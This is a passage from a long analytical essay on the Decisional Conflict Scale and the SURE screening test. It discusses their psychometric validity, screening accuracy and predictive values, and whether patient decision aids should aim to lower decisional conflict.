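Pozzar and colleagues examined the items one at a time, using answers from two trials of a decision aid for men with early prostate cancer, collected before the men began treatment. In the first trial, 473 men completed the original statements. The researchers left out the effective decision items, which are only for people who have already decided, and analyzed the other 12. In the second trial, 365 men completed the 10-item version.

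Their method, item response theory, assumes that each man has some underlying level of conflict, θ, which his answers reveal imperfectly. In the model they used, the probability that he gives a particular answer, or one that shows more conflict, is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the level of conflict at which that probability is one half, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates men with more conflict from men with less. Suppose one man is half a standard deviation below b and another is half a standard deviation above it. With a discrimination of 3.8, the highest Pozzar and colleagues found among the 12 items, the probability is 13% for the first man and 87% for the second. With a discrimination of 0.68, the probabilities are 42% and 58%, so the answer is only weak evidence of which man is more conflicted.

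The item about choosing without pressure from others had a discrimination of 0.68. The item about having enough support was nearly as weak, at 0.89, while most of the rest had values of 1.6 or more. In the 10-item version, these two items had even lower values, 0.4 and 0.6. Even very conflicted men were likely to report that they had enough support and were under no pressure. Cronbach's alpha for the support subscale was 0.57 in the first trial and 0.34 in the second. *Validity of a Low Literacy Version of the Decisional Conflict Scale* (Linder, Swank and colleagues, 2011) had also found low values, between 0.47 and 0.60, in men eligible for prostate cancer screening.

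Pozzar and colleagues question whether these items belong in a measure of conflict. But a weak link with conflict doesn't mean the pressure item is bad at detecting pressure. Pressure can make people feel torn, but it can also make them feel certain, as Paul's adviser did. The pressure item is the only one that could directly show that someone had pushed the patient into a choice, and it barely affects the total. A patient who strongly disagrees that he is choosing freely, and strongly agrees with everything else, scores 6 out of 100.

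The most informative items were those about knowing the benefits and knowing the risks and side effects. The 12 items measured conflict precisely from about two standard deviations below the average to three above it, whereas the 10-item version gave little or no information beyond 1.5 standard deviations either side of the average. To test whether the answer options caused this difference, Pozzar and colleagues took the first group's answers and merged the five options into three. Precision fell in the same men, especially among those with little conflict. Researchers using the short version will therefore struggle to distinguish fairly sure people from extremely sure ones.

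### Valid as a measure of what?

Sprosen and colleagues found that earlier reviews discussed the DCS more than any other measure of informed choice, and generally agreed that it had several kinds of validity, including "criterion validity". They also judged 10 of the 16 reviews to be at high risk of bias. Criterion validity normally means agreement with an accepted standard, which preference-sensitive decisions lack. Lu and colleagues, for example, compared the DCS with whether people said they were sure elsewhere in the same questionnaire.

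The evidence supports the total score as a measure of how conflicted people feel and as a rough predictor of delay and regret. The evidence is much weaker for the separate subscales, and it does not establish that people with low scores have deliberated well. Some researchers argue that a measure of whether decision aids work needs a different kind of validation. Lu and colleagues provide the closest evidence about deliberation, finding that people who had read more of the information provided reported less conflict. This is consistent with low scores reflecting better deliberation, but the respondents reported their own reading, and people who already felt confident may have been more willing to read.

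O'Connor cites a study in Chile in support of the scale. Women in disadvantaged areas completed a Spanish translation of the 10-item version, and their scores distinguished those who were actively deliberating from everyone else. This is evidence that the scale detects felt conflict. But the comparison group combined women who had already chosen with women who were not considering the options at all, so the study doesn't show whether the scale can tell those two groups apart.

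## Can four questions detect decisional conflict in a clinic?

The SURE test is a short substitute for the DCS, which takes too long to fill in and score during an ordinary appointment. In one large study, it identified nearly everyone with a high DCS score, but in a later study it missed two-thirds of the parents whom the DCS classed as conflicted. Neither study examined whether the test identifies people who have deliberated badly.

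O'Connor and the physician France Légaré published the test in 2008. It consists of four questions:

1. Do you feel sure about the best choice for you?
2. Do you know the benefits and risks of each option?
3. Are you clear about which benefits and risks matter most to you?
4. Do you have enough support and advice to make a choice?

SURE is an acronym of the four topics: sure of myself, understand information, risk-benefit ratio, encouragement. Each "yes" scores 1 and each "no" scores 0, so high scores mean little conflict, the reverse of the DCS. According to O'Connor's manual, a score of 3 or less, meaning at least one "no", indicates decisional conflict.

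The SURE test was modeled on CAGE, a set of four yes/no questions that doctors use to screen for alcohol problems. In *Le dépistage du conflit décisionnel chez les patients en soins primaires*, a master's thesis on the SURE test, Ferron Parayre (2013) explains that a positive result identifies patients who probably have significant conflict and should complete the full 16-item scale, but is not a diagnosis.

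The questions match four of the five DCS subscales. The test leaves out the fifth, effective decision, because it is meant for people who are still deliberating. The test also loses some detail, because a patient who knows the benefits of an operation but not its risks has to answer "yes" or "no" to a question about both, with no "unsure" option. It omits the DCS item about pressure from other people, so Paul could answer "yes" to everything without considering whether his adviser had pushed him.

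Researchers have not always been clear about which scores count as positive. *Exploring the impact of a decision support intervention on vascular access decisions*, a protocol for a study of dialysis patients, describes scores below 3 as indicating conflict in one sentence and scores of 3 or less as positive in the next. The difference is large in practice, because exactly half of the 98 patients in Ferron Parayre's data who gave at least one "no" gave only one, which is a score of 3.

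### The first test

Légaré, Kearing and colleagues (2010), in *Are you SURE?*, tested the questions on two groups. The first was 123 pregnant women in Quebec City who were considering prenatal screening for Down syndrome. They also completed the DCS, and the two scores correlated at −0.46, which is in the expected direction but only moderate for two questionnaires on the same subject. The answers to the four questions were not very consistent with each other either (Cronbach's alpha 0.54). The question about support was almost unrelated to the total, probably because 98% of the women answered "yes" to it.

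The second group was 1,474 patients referred to video decision aids about conditions such as arthritis, back pain and cancer. They did not complete the DCS, so the researchers checked whether patients with lower SURE scores were less likely to have chosen a treatment.

| SURE score | Patients | Had chosen a treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 981 | 96% |
| 3 | 272 | 66% |
| 2 | 147 | 59% |
| 1 | 54 | 54% |
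| 0 | 20 | 65% |

The big drop comes with the first "no", and further "no" answers make little difference, which supports counting a single "no" as a positive result. But more than 60% of the patients with a positive result had already chosen. About 40 of the 225 patients who had not chosen answered "yes" to all four questions, including the one about feeling sure. Some of them may have had a clear favorite and been waiting to discuss it with a doctor.

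The answers also varied by condition. Of patients with prostate cancer, 96% said they knew the benefits and risks, but only 59% felt sure of the best choice. The figures for early breast cancer surgery were nearly identical, while 80% of patients with hip arthritis felt sure. The total score alone would not show a doctor that many of these cancer patients felt informed but unsure of the best choice.

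### Antibiotics: few conflicted patients missed

Légaré's group then tested SURE as a screening test, in Ferron Parayre, Labrecque and colleagues' *Validation of SURE, a Four-Item Clinical Checklist for Detecting Decisional Conflict* (2014). The patients had coughs, sore throats, ear infections and similar complaints, and had discussed antibiotics with a family doctor. They were taking part in a trial of a course that trained doctors to share such decisions with patients. After the appointment, 654 of them completed both questionnaires. The researchers counted a DCS score above 37.5 as clinically significant conflict, and Ferron Parayre's thesis gives the counts:

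| | DCS above 37.5 | DCS 37.5 or below |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "no" on SURE | 32 | 63 |
| Four "yes" answers | 2 | 557 |

Sensitivity is the proportion of people with a condition whom a test identifies, here 32 of 34, or 94%. Specificity is the proportion of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears, here 557 of 620, or 90%. Because only 34 patients were in conflict, the sensitivity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 99%. Both patients SURE missed had left with an immediate antibiotic prescription, but two people are too few to show a pattern.

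These figures are probably somewhat too good, because the patients answered the SURE questions and then the DCS in the same booklet. Someone who has just answered "no" when asked if she knows the benefits and risks is likely to disagree with a statement that she knows them. Ferron Parayre acknowledges that this may have inflated the results. She argues that giving the two together was justified because conflict can change from one day to the next, but suggests that randomly mixing the questions would have been better.

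Patients who had talked to a doctor about a cough gave 174 "no" answers. Of these, 122 were to the questions about knowing the benefits and risks and about which of them mattered most, and only 52 were to the questions about feeling sure and having support. So these patients were more often sure without feeling informed, while patients who had watched a video about a serious condition tended to feel informed but unsure.

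### Parents: most conflict missed

The test did much worse five years later in *SURE Test Accuracy for Decisional Conflict Screening among Parents Making Decisions* (Boland, Légaré and colleagues, 2019), which studied 185 parents who had made a decision about their child's health in primary care. Sensitivity was 32% (95% confidence interval 20% to 44%) and specificity was 96%. Boland and colleagues still called the test acceptable for screening, but warned that clinicians cannot rely on a negative result to rule out conflict. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, since a screening test that misses two-thirds of cases is not much use for finding them.

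Part of the explanation may be that these parents felt very little conflict. Their average DCS score was 4.2 out of 100, and at least three-quarters answered "yes" to every SURE question. With an average that low, no more than 20 of the 185 could have scored above 37.5, even if all the others had scored zero. Any estimate of sensitivity from so few people would be rough.

But the confidence interval is too narrow for a group of 20. By the usual formula, an interval from 20% to 44% would need nearly 60 conflicted parents, and the researchers also adjusted for families sharing clinics, which normally widens an interval. The most likely explanation is that they counted much milder conflict than the 2014 study did. Boland and colleagues also provided an additional analysis "with higher cutoff", which suggests the same explanation.

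A lower DCS threshold would reduce SURE's sensitivity because the DCS lets people express mild doubt and SURE does not. If the threshold were 25, a mother who chose "agree" rather than "strongly agree" for every DCS statement would count as conflicted. But she would probably answer "yes" to all four SURE questions, so she would count as a case that SURE missed.

The two studies may share some families. Both used data from a cluster randomized trial in primary care. Boland's team started with 201 parents, and the antibiotic trial included 201 children. If these are the same families, differences between parents and other patients cannot explain the drop in sensitivity. The four questions missed only two people in the 2014 analysis, so the 32% sensitivity among parents would have to come mainly from a change in what counted as conflict.

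### How often is a positive result right?

A clinician who has a patient's answers needs to know how likely that patient is to have decisional conflict. That depends on how accurate the test is and how common such conflict is among similar patients.

In the antibiotic study, 5.2% of patients were in conflict. Out of 1,000 such patients, 52 would be in conflict and SURE would pick out 49 of them. It would also flag about 10% of the other 948, which is 97 people. So 49 of the 146 positive results, or 34%, would be right. This proportion is called the positive predictive value:

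PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Ferron Parayre cites a trial in which 52% of undecided men considering a vasectomy were in conflict. Among 1,000 such men, SURE would correctly flag 489 of the 520 in conflict and wrongly flag 49 of the other 480, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity as before. About 91% of the positive results would be right.

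The same calculation with the 2019 figures shows where the two studies disagree.

| | Conflict in 5.2% of patients | Conflict in 52% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result is right, 2014 figures | 34% | 91% |
| Positive result is right, 2019 figures | 30% | 90% |
| Negative result is right, 2014 figures | 99.6% | 93% |
| Negative result is right, 2019 figures | 96% | 57% |

A "no" means about the same in both studies, but four "yes" answers are not equally reliable. On the 2019 figures, they would correctly rule out conflict only slightly more than half the time among the undecided men. The 96% in the other column is only slightly better than the 94.8% a doctor would get by skipping the test and assuming that nobody was in conflict.

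These projections are rough because they assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group to another, and the two studies probably defined conflict differently. Clinicians also seldom know how common conflict is among their own patients. In the 14 primary care studies that Ferron Parayre reviewed, its prevalence ranged from 1.9% to 72.1%, partly because researchers used different thresholds. But the 1.9% and the 52% both came from men considering vasectomy and used the same threshold, so knowing the type of decision is not enough to predict how common conflict will be.

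Ferron Parayre estimates that if 5% of American patients who see a doctor about a respiratory infection are in decisional conflict, that is about 1.5 million people a year, and she takes this as a reason to screen. Screening every such patient would also wrongly flag about 3 million others. That may be acceptable, since a false positive usually leads to a few more minutes of conversation, but she found no study of whether the benefits of screening justify the cost.

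### Checking one questionnaire against another

In all these figures, a "right" SURE result is simply one that matches the DCS result. Ferron Parayre and her colleagues call the DCS the gold standard, but it is another self-report, and the SURE questions are condensed versions of its items. High agreement shows that four questions can stand in for 16, but it can't show that either questionnaire detects people who deliberate poorly, such as Paul, whom researchers would have counted as a correct negative.

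The comparison with CAGE therefore makes SURE look better than it should. Ferron Parayre notes that a meta-analysis found an average sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 68% for CAGE, both lower than SURE's in her study. But the studies in that meta-analysis compared CAGE with the criteria for a psychiatric diagnosis, which is a harder test than agreeing with a longer questionnaire about the same feelings.

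The 2014 data include some outcomes other than the DCS. Two weeks after the appointment, patients with a positive SURE result regretted their decision more. But they were no less likely to have stuck to it, and no more likely to have gone back to the doctor about the same illness. The link with regret suggests a "no" is worth following up, though regret is also self-reported.

### What to do with a "no"

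A "no" is most useful for starting a conversation about that question. Université Laval's guide to O'Connor and Légaré's *The SURE test* (2008) suggests different responses for each question. If patients don't know the benefits and risks, the clinician can go through the information again or help them list their questions. If they are unclear about what matters most to them, they can talk to people who have faced the same choice. If they lack support, they may need to talk to someone they trust, or get practical help with money, transport or childcare.

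If a patient does not feel sure, the guide's only suggestion is to offer to delay the decision. This is sensible if waiting is safe. It also avoids pressing a patient in decisional equipoise, who may be right to answer "no".

Screening only works if the clinician can tell who answered. An NHS England form uses O'Connor and Legare's *The SURE Test* (2008) to ask patients how they feel about a decision they have already made with their clinician. The form includes the clinician's name but tells patients not to give their own. The answers might show that many of a doctor's patients feel uninformed, but nobody can follow up with those patients, so this use of the test is closer to a satisfaction survey than to a screen.

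Four "yes" answers are much less informative. They mean that the patient reports no problem on these four points, and on the 2019 figures they do not rule out conflict as the DCS measures it. They also do not establish that the patient could name the main risks, has considered the alternatives or is choosing freely, so the clinician still has to ask about those things directly.

Some people are never asked the four questions. *Parental decision making involvement and decisional conflict* describes a survey at a children's hospital that used SURE after appointments. Parents who thought no decision had been discussed were told to stop before reaching SURE. That was reasonable for the survey's purpose, but a parent who did not realize there was a choice may have needed more help than one who felt torn.

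Researchers can partly fill these gaps by also asking what happened in the appointment. *Development and psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument*, a study of lung cancer screening, combined SURE with four questions about whether the clinician had discussed the options, the pros and the cons, and had asked what the patient preferred. Patients can misremember a conversation, but Paul would at least have been asked whether anyone had mentioned the drawbacks of surgery.

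## Should a decision aid try to lower decisional conflict?

A decision aid should try to remove some causes of decisional conflict, such as ignorance and pressure from others, but it should not try to make people certain. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2007. Many of them judge aids by the total DCS score, which improves when people become more certain for any reason.

### Nelson, Vickers and their critics

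Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, called the goal of reducing decisional conflict "conceptually untenable" and proposed dropping it. They accepted that aids should help patients make informed choices that fit their preferences. Anyone who counts lower conflict as a success assumes that conflict is bad for decisions. But they pointed out that thinking properly about one's goals and the possible outcomes can increase conflict. Paul, for example, might feel more of it if he learned about the risk of impotence.

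This shows that conflict can rise for a good reason, but not how often it does. If most people feel less torn after deliberating well, a lower average score might still be a good sign. In *Decisional Conflict, Regret, and the Burden of Rational Decision Making* (2017), Vickers answered that even if a good process tends to lower conflict, it doesn't follow that lower conflict is a sign of a good process.

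Whether a low score on the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) is a sign of careful deliberation depends on how often careless patients also score low. Suppose that half of patients deliberate carefully, and that 70% of them score low. If only 30% of the careless patients score low, then 70% of all low scorers were careful, and a low score is useful evidence of careful deliberation. If 80% of the careless patients score low, the figure is 47%, and a low score is slight evidence of carelessness. The second case is plausible, since careless patients can settle a choice by following a confident adviser or bolstering one option. Researchers can't tell which case they are in from the DCS alone, because they would also need to know which patients had been careful.

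In a letter replying to Vickers, Misra-Hebert and Kattan (2017) agreed that people making rational decisions need not avoid conflict. But they thought conflict should be "a temporary state that eventually leads to certainty about the final choice", through either the patient's own careful thought or a doctor's clear recommendation.

Kaltoft and colleagues accuse them of denying that decisional equipoise is possible and of implicitly supporting false certainty for therapeutic reasons. That is a harsh reading, because Martin could recognize that monitoring and surgery are about equally good for him, pick monitoring, and be certain that his choice is final. But the DCS doesn't measure this kind of certainty. Its items cover whether he is clear about the best choice and whether the decision is easy, and he should answer no to both.

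The letter has two other problems. Paul also became certain through a clear recommendation, so certainty reached that way can't be enough. And if conflict is supposed to be temporary, a high score just after someone has used an aid may only mean they are still thinking.

### The case for reducing conflict

Some people find decisions very distressing. *Ottawa Decision Support Tutorial* (O'Connor, Stacey and Boland, 2015) cites a survey in which 54% of people who had decided about placing a relative in an institution reported physical stress from the decision, as did 46% of those who had decided about medical treatment. Half of those deciding about a relative also delayed the decision, compared with 20% of those deciding about surgery. In *Cancer Patients’ Experiences of Burden when Involved in Treatment Decision Making*, some patients feared choosing wrongly because they could not undo the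 choice, and expected to blame themselves if the outcome was bad. Some wished their clinicians had given them more direction. It would be unkind to leave such patients in distress on the theory that conflict makes people think.

Regret is harder to interpret. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients*, a study of cancer patients with devices implanted to deliver drugs into a vein, linked higher conflict with more regret. But the patients reported both at the same time, after the device was in place, and the researchers caution that the questionnaires may overlap, particularly on the uncertainty and effective decision subscales. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* has a better design because the researchers asked about regret two weeks after the appointment. Even so, a hard choice could cause both the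 conflict and the later regret, so making patients feel surer might not prevent the regret.

O'Connor and colleagues want clinicians to address the causes of decisional conflict that they can change. If a woman's family insists that she should breastfeed, a clinician can help her work out whose opinions matter to her, plan what to tell them and rehearse the conversation. If she then feels less torn, the clinician has helped her.

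They also give the example of Maria, who is 51 and unsure whether to take hormone therapy for severe hot flashes. Her clinician asks her to rate what matters to her with up to five stars. She gives five to relieving her symptoms and two to avoiding blood clots, which affect about 1 in 1,000 women like her each year, and decides to try the treatment. The exercise makes her choice clear partly because it includes only one benefit and one risk, even though nobody has misled her or told her what to do. If it had listed another serious risk, she might have found the choice much closer.

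Nelson and Vickers could accept all of this, because these clinicians are addressing causes of conflict, not just trying to lower a score. O'Connor and colleagues also concede that although people who have already chosen usually have less conflict, it "will often increase" if they receive decision support. They recognize premature closure too, and warn that people who have decided hastily may not welcome new information. By their own account, a good aid could well raise Paul's score. It may also raise the scores of patients who did not realize that a decision was being made, a group they put at about half.

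The main goal in the Ottawa framework is an informed decision that fits the patient's values. A patient can make such a decision without feeling sure, so the defenders can drop certainty as a goal and keep most of their theory.

Writing for the International Patient Decision Aid Standards group, Sepucha and colleagues suggested assessing the decision-making process with the informed and values clarity subscales of the DCS, but did not include the uncertainty subscale (quoted in Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput, 2020, *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted*). They also suggested asking whether patients recognized that there was a decision, discussed their goals with clinicians and took part in deciding.

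Many researchers use the whole scale anyway. Kaltoft and colleagues found that 63 of the 105 studies in Cochrane's 2017 review of decision aids used the DCS. *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder*, a more recent evaluation of an aid, also used all 16 items.

### Uncertainty in 20 trials

Kaltoft and colleagues thought the objection to the uncertainty items was conceptual and did not depend on data, but they wanted to know whether the items also made a practical difference. They took the 20 trials in Cochrane's pooled analysis that reported all five subscales and compared the uncertainty score in each group with the average of the other four.

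| | Decision aid | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which uncertainty was the worst subscale | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Uncertainty compared with the other four, on average | 46% higher | 22% higher |
| Range across trials | 1.0 to 3.3 times | 0.8 to 2.2 times |

Kaltoft and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty items make decision aids look less effective than they are. This is probably right, but the percentages make the problem look bigger than it is. Suppose the other four subscales all average 40 with usual care and 30 with the aid. Based on the percentages in the table, uncertainty would then be about 49 with usual care and 44 with the aid. The aid would lower the total score by about 9 points, compared with 10 without the uncertainty items. They did not report the actual results with those items removed.

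In five of the 20 trials, people who used the aid were more uncertain than people who received usual care. Kaltoft and colleagues suggest that these aids may have improved decisions by showing people that the choice was close. In three of these trials, people who used the aid also felt better informed, which fits that explanation.

The other two trials do not fit it so well. People who used the aid felt better informed in 18 of the 20 trials, so these two must be the only exceptions. An aid that leaves people feeling no better informed and less sure may simply have confused them. Uncertainty rose in only three of the other 18 trials, so learning about the options does not usually seem to make people less sure. Kaltoft and colleagues did not say whether any of the five increases was larger than chance would produce.

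In one study, women with early breast cancer received genetic test results to help them decide about chemotherapy. Their uncertainty score was 41% higher than the average of the other subscales, both before and after they got the results. A high uncertainty score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the decision more than the support people receive.

The SURE test is more exposed to the same problem because its question about feeling sure makes up 25% of the score, while the three uncertainty items in the DCS make up 19%.

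### How an accurate aid can lose to a misleading one

Kaltoft and colleagues introduced the term "false clarity bias" for the incentive to make a close choice look clear because the outcome measure rewards certainty. A simple calculation shows how the bias could work.

Suppose Martin cares equally about getting rid of his cancer and avoiding side effects, so each has a weight of 0.5. He rates surgery 0.8 out of 1 for getting rid of the cancer and 0.3 for avoiding side effects. He rates monitoring 0.3 and 0.8. The value of each option is the sum of its ratings multiplied by their weights:

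Surgery = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.55

Monitoring = (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.55

Martin is in decisional equipoise, and an accurate aid would help him see that. Suppose a second aid barely mentions impotence, so he rates surgery 0.7 for avoiding side effects. Surgery then scores 0.75, and the choice looks easy.

These are the results if he answers the DCS as he did earlier, disagreeing with the three uncertainty items after using the accurate aid and strongly agreeing with all the other items.

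| | Accurate aid | Misleading aid |
|---|---|---|
| Total DCS score | 14 | 0 |
| Uncertainty subscale | 75 | 0 |
| Informed subscale | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the risk of impotence | Yes | No |

If half the patients in a trial were like Martin and the rest scored the same with either aid, the accurate aid would do worse by 7 points on average. In Cochrane's 2017 pooled analysis, decision aids did better than usual care by an average of 7.2 points, so a 7-point difference would roughly cancel the typical benefit.

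Half is probably too many, but nobody knows the real proportion. O'Connor and colleagues write that there is no clear best choice for 86% of some 3,000 treatments, but more than half of those have too little evidence to judge, and others are probably beneficial. Neither is the same as a well-informed patient finding two options about equally good.

A decision aid can mislead patients without anyone intending it to. For example, a developer might test two drafts, find that patients feel surer after reading the one with the shorter passage on side effects, and keep that one.

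The misleading aid can harm other patients even if it only spares Martin some worry, the options being equally good for him. Another man might give a weight of 0.8 to avoiding side effects and 0.2 to getting rid of the cancer. With accurate information, monitoring scores 0.70 for him and surgery 0.40. With the misleading aid, surgery scores 0.72 and monitoring 0.70, so he has an operation that suits him badly. Kaltoft and colleagues are right that comforting patients does not justify misrepresenting uncertainty, whether an aid or a clinician does it.

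Dropping the uncertainty items would stop the scale from penalizing accuracy, but the scores would still not show which aid is misleading, because Martin feels fully informed in both cases.

### Is decision quality one thing?

Kaltoft and colleagues also object more generally to using the DCS to evaluate aids. They distinguish reflective constructs, which cause people's answers on a questionnaire, from formative constructs, which are composed of those answers. Anxiety is usually treated as reflective. It can make someone both restless and tense, so questions about these symptoms should give similar results. Health-related quality of life is formative. Pain and poor mobility lower it but are not caused by it, and someone in pain may walk perfectly well.

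They argue that decision quality is formative too, since a patient can know all the facts and still be under pressure. If so, much of the statistical work on the DCS has no bearing on whether it measures decision quality. Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis test whether items correlate, and the parts of a formative construct don't have to. COSMIN, a group that sets standards for health questionnaires, agrees that internal consistency is irrelevant for such constructs.

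The DCS seems to mix items that describe conflict with items that describe its causes. "I feel sure about what to choose" describes conflict itself, while O'Connor treats feeling uninformed or pressured as a cause of conflict. This mix may help explain why the support items fitted so poorly with the others when Pozzar and colleagues assumed in their analysis that a single level of conflict drove all the answers.

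The result for a formative construct also depends on how much weight each part gets. Suppose that people who use one aid average 10 on the informed subscale and 50 on uncertainty, while people who use another average 40 and 10. Lower scores are better. If both subscales count equally, the second aid does better, with an overall score of 25 against 30. If the informed subscale gets 70% of the weight, the first does better, with 22 against 31. The DCS gives every item equal weight, which is also a judgment about what matters. Kaltoft and colleagues think each patient should set the weights at the time of the decision.

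They propose their own measure, MyDecisionQuality (MDQ), which works this way. They acknowledge that it measures only "the construct of decision quality that MDQ measures", which is candid but gives other researchers little reason to adopt it. They did not run the usual statistical tests on it, which they consider inappropriate. That objection is reasonable for tests of whether the items correlate, but it would still be useful to know whether patients give similar weights from one day to the next.

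A more serious objection is that Dowie and colleagues don't want evaluations of decision aids to test knowledge objectively or check whether people's choices match their values. They argue that someone has to choose the questions for a knowledge test, and that the answers may not be relevant to the decision. That's true, but it is hard to see how the risk of impotence could be irrelevant to a man considering prostate surgery. Without such a test, Paul could score very well. A persuasive adviser could also change the weights by convincing him that side effects hardly matter.

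Dowie and colleagues accept that their preferences are no more neutral than anyone else's, and say that every measure of an aid's quality reflects the interests of the people who made it. On its own, this would weaken their case against the DCS, because researchers could reply that they value certainty. The argument about false clarity is stronger because it does not depend on preferences. For example, an aid that understates the risk of impotence is inaccurate whatever patients or researchers value.

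### Which subscales can serve as goals

Improving scores on the informed subscale is a reasonable goal if patients also take a knowledge test covering the main benefits and harms of every option. Feeling informed has some value in itself, and Shepherd notes that good decision-making is thought to require both being informed and feeling informed. But O'Connor and colleagues themselves say clinicians still have to find out what patients know.

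Values clarity is harder to justify as a goal. Nelson and colleagues doubted that existing aids could or should clarify people's values, and wanted more research before anyone routinely endorsed exercises for doing so. Shepherd explains that these exercises are often based on the assumption that people already have settled preferences to uncover. If people instead form their preferences during the exercise, its wording and choice of items could shape what they want. Evaluators should therefore check that the exercise presents the options evenly and that people's choices match the values they expressed.

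One of the values clarity items also penalizes equipoise. Respondents rate whether they are clear about which matters more to them, the benefits or the risks and side effects. Martin cares about both equally, so he might disagree, and his values clarity score would rise from 0 to 25 even though he knows what he values. Evaluators could leave this item out, as the 10-item version does.

Freeing people from pressure is worthwhile even if it doesn't lower decisional conflict. But the support subscale is a poor way to tell whether an aid has freed them, because people like Paul may not notice the pressure. Evaluators could learn more by looking at what the aid or the clinician told the patient.

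A decision aid should not aim to improve scores on the effective decision subscale, because people can be just as pleased with a careless choice. It should not aim to improve scores on the uncertainty subscale either, though these are worth reporting separately. An unsure patient who does badly on the knowledge test probably needs more information. If an unsure patient knows the facts, the choice may be close, and hearing that either option is reasonable may help more than another attempt to make one look better.

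## Do people who feel informed and clear actually know more and choose by their values?

Decision aids usually increase both people's knowledge and their sense of being informed. But when researchers measure both in the same people, those who feel well informed often know little more than the rest, so the feeling is not a reliable substitute for a knowledge test. There is less evidence about values, and some of it suggests that people can choose in line with their values without feeling any clearer about them.

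The 2024 Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, pooled the results of trials that compared decision aids with usual care.

| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
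| Informed choice that matches values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret | No clear difference | 22 |

If 30% of people made an informed choice that matched their values under usual care, a ratio of 1.75 would mean about 53% did so with a decision aid. The Cochrane reviewers rated the evidence for this result as moderate-certainty because so few of the 209 trials measured it. They rated the evidence for every other result in the table as high-certainty.

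Decision aids have increased both people's knowledge and their sense of being informed. Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) reported in *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* that the aids raised knowledge by 14 points and lowered feeling uninformed by 7. More detailed aids did slightly better than simpler ones, by 5 points on knowledge and 3 on feeling uninformed.

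### Why two averages can rise together

These averages do not show that the patients who feel informed are the ones who know more. Four imaginary patients, scored out of 100 under usual care and then with a decision aid, illustrate this.

| Patient | Knowledge | Feeling informed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 → 52 | 50 → 60 |
| B | 40 → 52 | 70 → 80 |
| C | 60 → 72 | 50 → 60 |
| D | 60 → 72 | 70 → 80 |
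| Average | 50 → 62 | 60 → 70 |

Both averages go up by about as much as in the Cochrane review, but the correlation between knowledge and feeling informed is zero both under usual care and with the aid. B feels much better informed than C but knows much less. The aid helps everyone equally, so it doesn't change whatever made B confident and C doubtful, such as temperament or trust in a doctor. Pooling all eight pairs of scores would give a correlation of 0.23, but entirely because the aid raises both scores.

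The gains in knowledge and in feeling informed need not occur in the same people. The averages would be the same if half the patients learned 24 points' worth of facts but felt no better informed, while the other half learned nothing but felt 20 points better informed. The two Cochrane figures also come from partly different sets of trials, since at least 49 of the 107 trials behind the knowledge result were not included in the result for feeling uninformed.

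In some trials, only knowledge or only decisional conflict improves. *Use of a decision aid did not decrease decisional conflict* compared 32 patients with carpal tunnel syndrome who used an aid with 34 who did not. Those who used it did better on a knowledge test (7.4 against 6.6), but the two groups' average DCS scores were almost identical (22 and 23).

In a trial at 10 American clinics, Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge*, found that women in the decision aid group felt more informed than women under usual care but did not clearly know more. They rated how informed they felt at 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 under usual care. They answered 70% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about half the women in the trial correctly answered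 a question about the risk of cancer coming back in the breast.

This trial is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 44% of the women in the decision aid group looked at the aid. Women in both groups also rated how informed they felt before seeing the surgeon but took the test afterward, when the surgeon may have already taught them the material. Still, women in the decision aid group felt better informed even after the researchers adjusted for whether they had reviewed any information. Perhaps being sent a website is enough to make some people feel informed. But the adjustment is imperfect, because the researchers asked the two groups different questions about what they had reviewed.

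### Asking and testing the same people

In *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?*, Sepucha, Fagerlin and colleagues (2010) used DECISIONS, a national telephone survey of 2,575 Americans aged 40 or older who had made a decision about medication, cancer screening or elective surgery in the previous two years. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how informed they had felt and answered factual questions about the decision. One question, which Sansom (2010) quotes in *Patients' healthcare-related decisions*, was "Of every 100 men, about how many die of prostate cancer?"

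Of these people, 36% gave themselves a 10, but they did not reliably know more than the others. The odds ratio linking knowledge with feeling extremely well informed was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.42), where 1 means no relationship. Trust was a better predictor, as people who trusted their doctors more were more likely to feel extremely well informed about all three kinds of decision. People with less education or lower incomes were also more likely to feel this way about medication and screening.

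An earlier analysis of the same survey, *How Does Feeling Informed Relate to Actually Being Informed?* (Sepucha, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008), estimated that 48% of people overestimated their knowledge, 31% judged it accurately and 21% underestimated it. These shares depend on how a self-rating out of 10 is matched to a score on four or five questions, so they are only a rough guide to how many people felt informed but were not.

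The relationship may vary with the type of decision. The odds ratio was 0.58 for screening, 0.99 for medication and 3.07 for surgery, although none was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it may be because surgeons have to explain an operation before a patient consents to it, whereas people hear about screening mostly from campaigns that encourage it. Some people may also have known the facts when they decided and forgotten them by the time of the survey.

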